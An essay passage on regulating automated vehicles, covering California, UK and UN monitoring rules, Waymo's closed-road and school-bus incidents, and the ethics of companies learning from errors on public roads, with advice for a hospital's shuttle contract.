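California adopted broader requirements in 2026. Sierra Daily News reports that the state's new rules extend data reporting, set standards for remote staff, and let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter. Notice of the zone would have to reach every car quickly, and the zone covers only emergencies that an official knows about.

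The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information. In 2025, ministers said they planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so much of this is not yet in force.

The UN rules of June 2026 make continued monitoring and reporting a condition of approval, but only in countries that apply them. Continued monitoring suits design-time uncertainty better than crash reporting, because a manufacturer can learn that an assumption is false before anyone is hurt. Rules written for public roads may not cover a private campus, so the hospital should write its own reporting duty into the contract. The contract could require the manufacturer to report every entry into a closed road within a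 day of the event, whether or not there was a collision.

### Learning at the public's expense

If a company relies on events in service to discover its mistakes, critics can fairly say that it is testing its product on people who had no choice. Waymo's passengers choose to ride, but a road worker beside a coned-off lane or a child getting off a bus in Austin never agreed to help the company find out whether its latest update works. They can avoid the cars only by staying away from the road.

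The usual reply is that the cars prevent more harm than they cause. If they injure fewer people than human drivers would, keeping them off the road until they make no mistakes would mean more injuries. Nobody consents to the mistakes of human drivers either, and learner drivers also practise in traffic.

This is a good defence of running the service if the crash comparison is sound. It is a weaker defence of taking a particular risk that the company could avoid while keeping most of the benefit. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were going to and from school, and Waymo refused. A pause of four hours on each of 180 school days would have covered about 8% of the hours in a year.

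Waymo could answer that its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Its safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The argument is reasonable if Waymo's cars commit fewer violations per encounter than people do. But a company that uses it should publish the comparison, because children bear the risk if the argument is wrong.

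Measuring only the overall benefit can also miss who gains and who loses. Freeway rides save passengers time, but when a car enters a closed lane, much of the risk falls on the people working there. Those workers may still be safer if Waymo's cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do, but showing this would require figures for road workers, not an average over all road users.

The company also has an interest in deciding that a fix is good enough, so someone outside it should be able to stop the service. In California the DMV had that power and used it two days after three cars drove into the roadworks near Burlingame. The hospital could keep a minibus on the campus for patients who don't want to ride in a shuttle. People who cross the campus on foot have no such alternative, so the hospital should show them the monthly count of closed-road entries and give their representatives a say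 in when the shuttles may return to a road.
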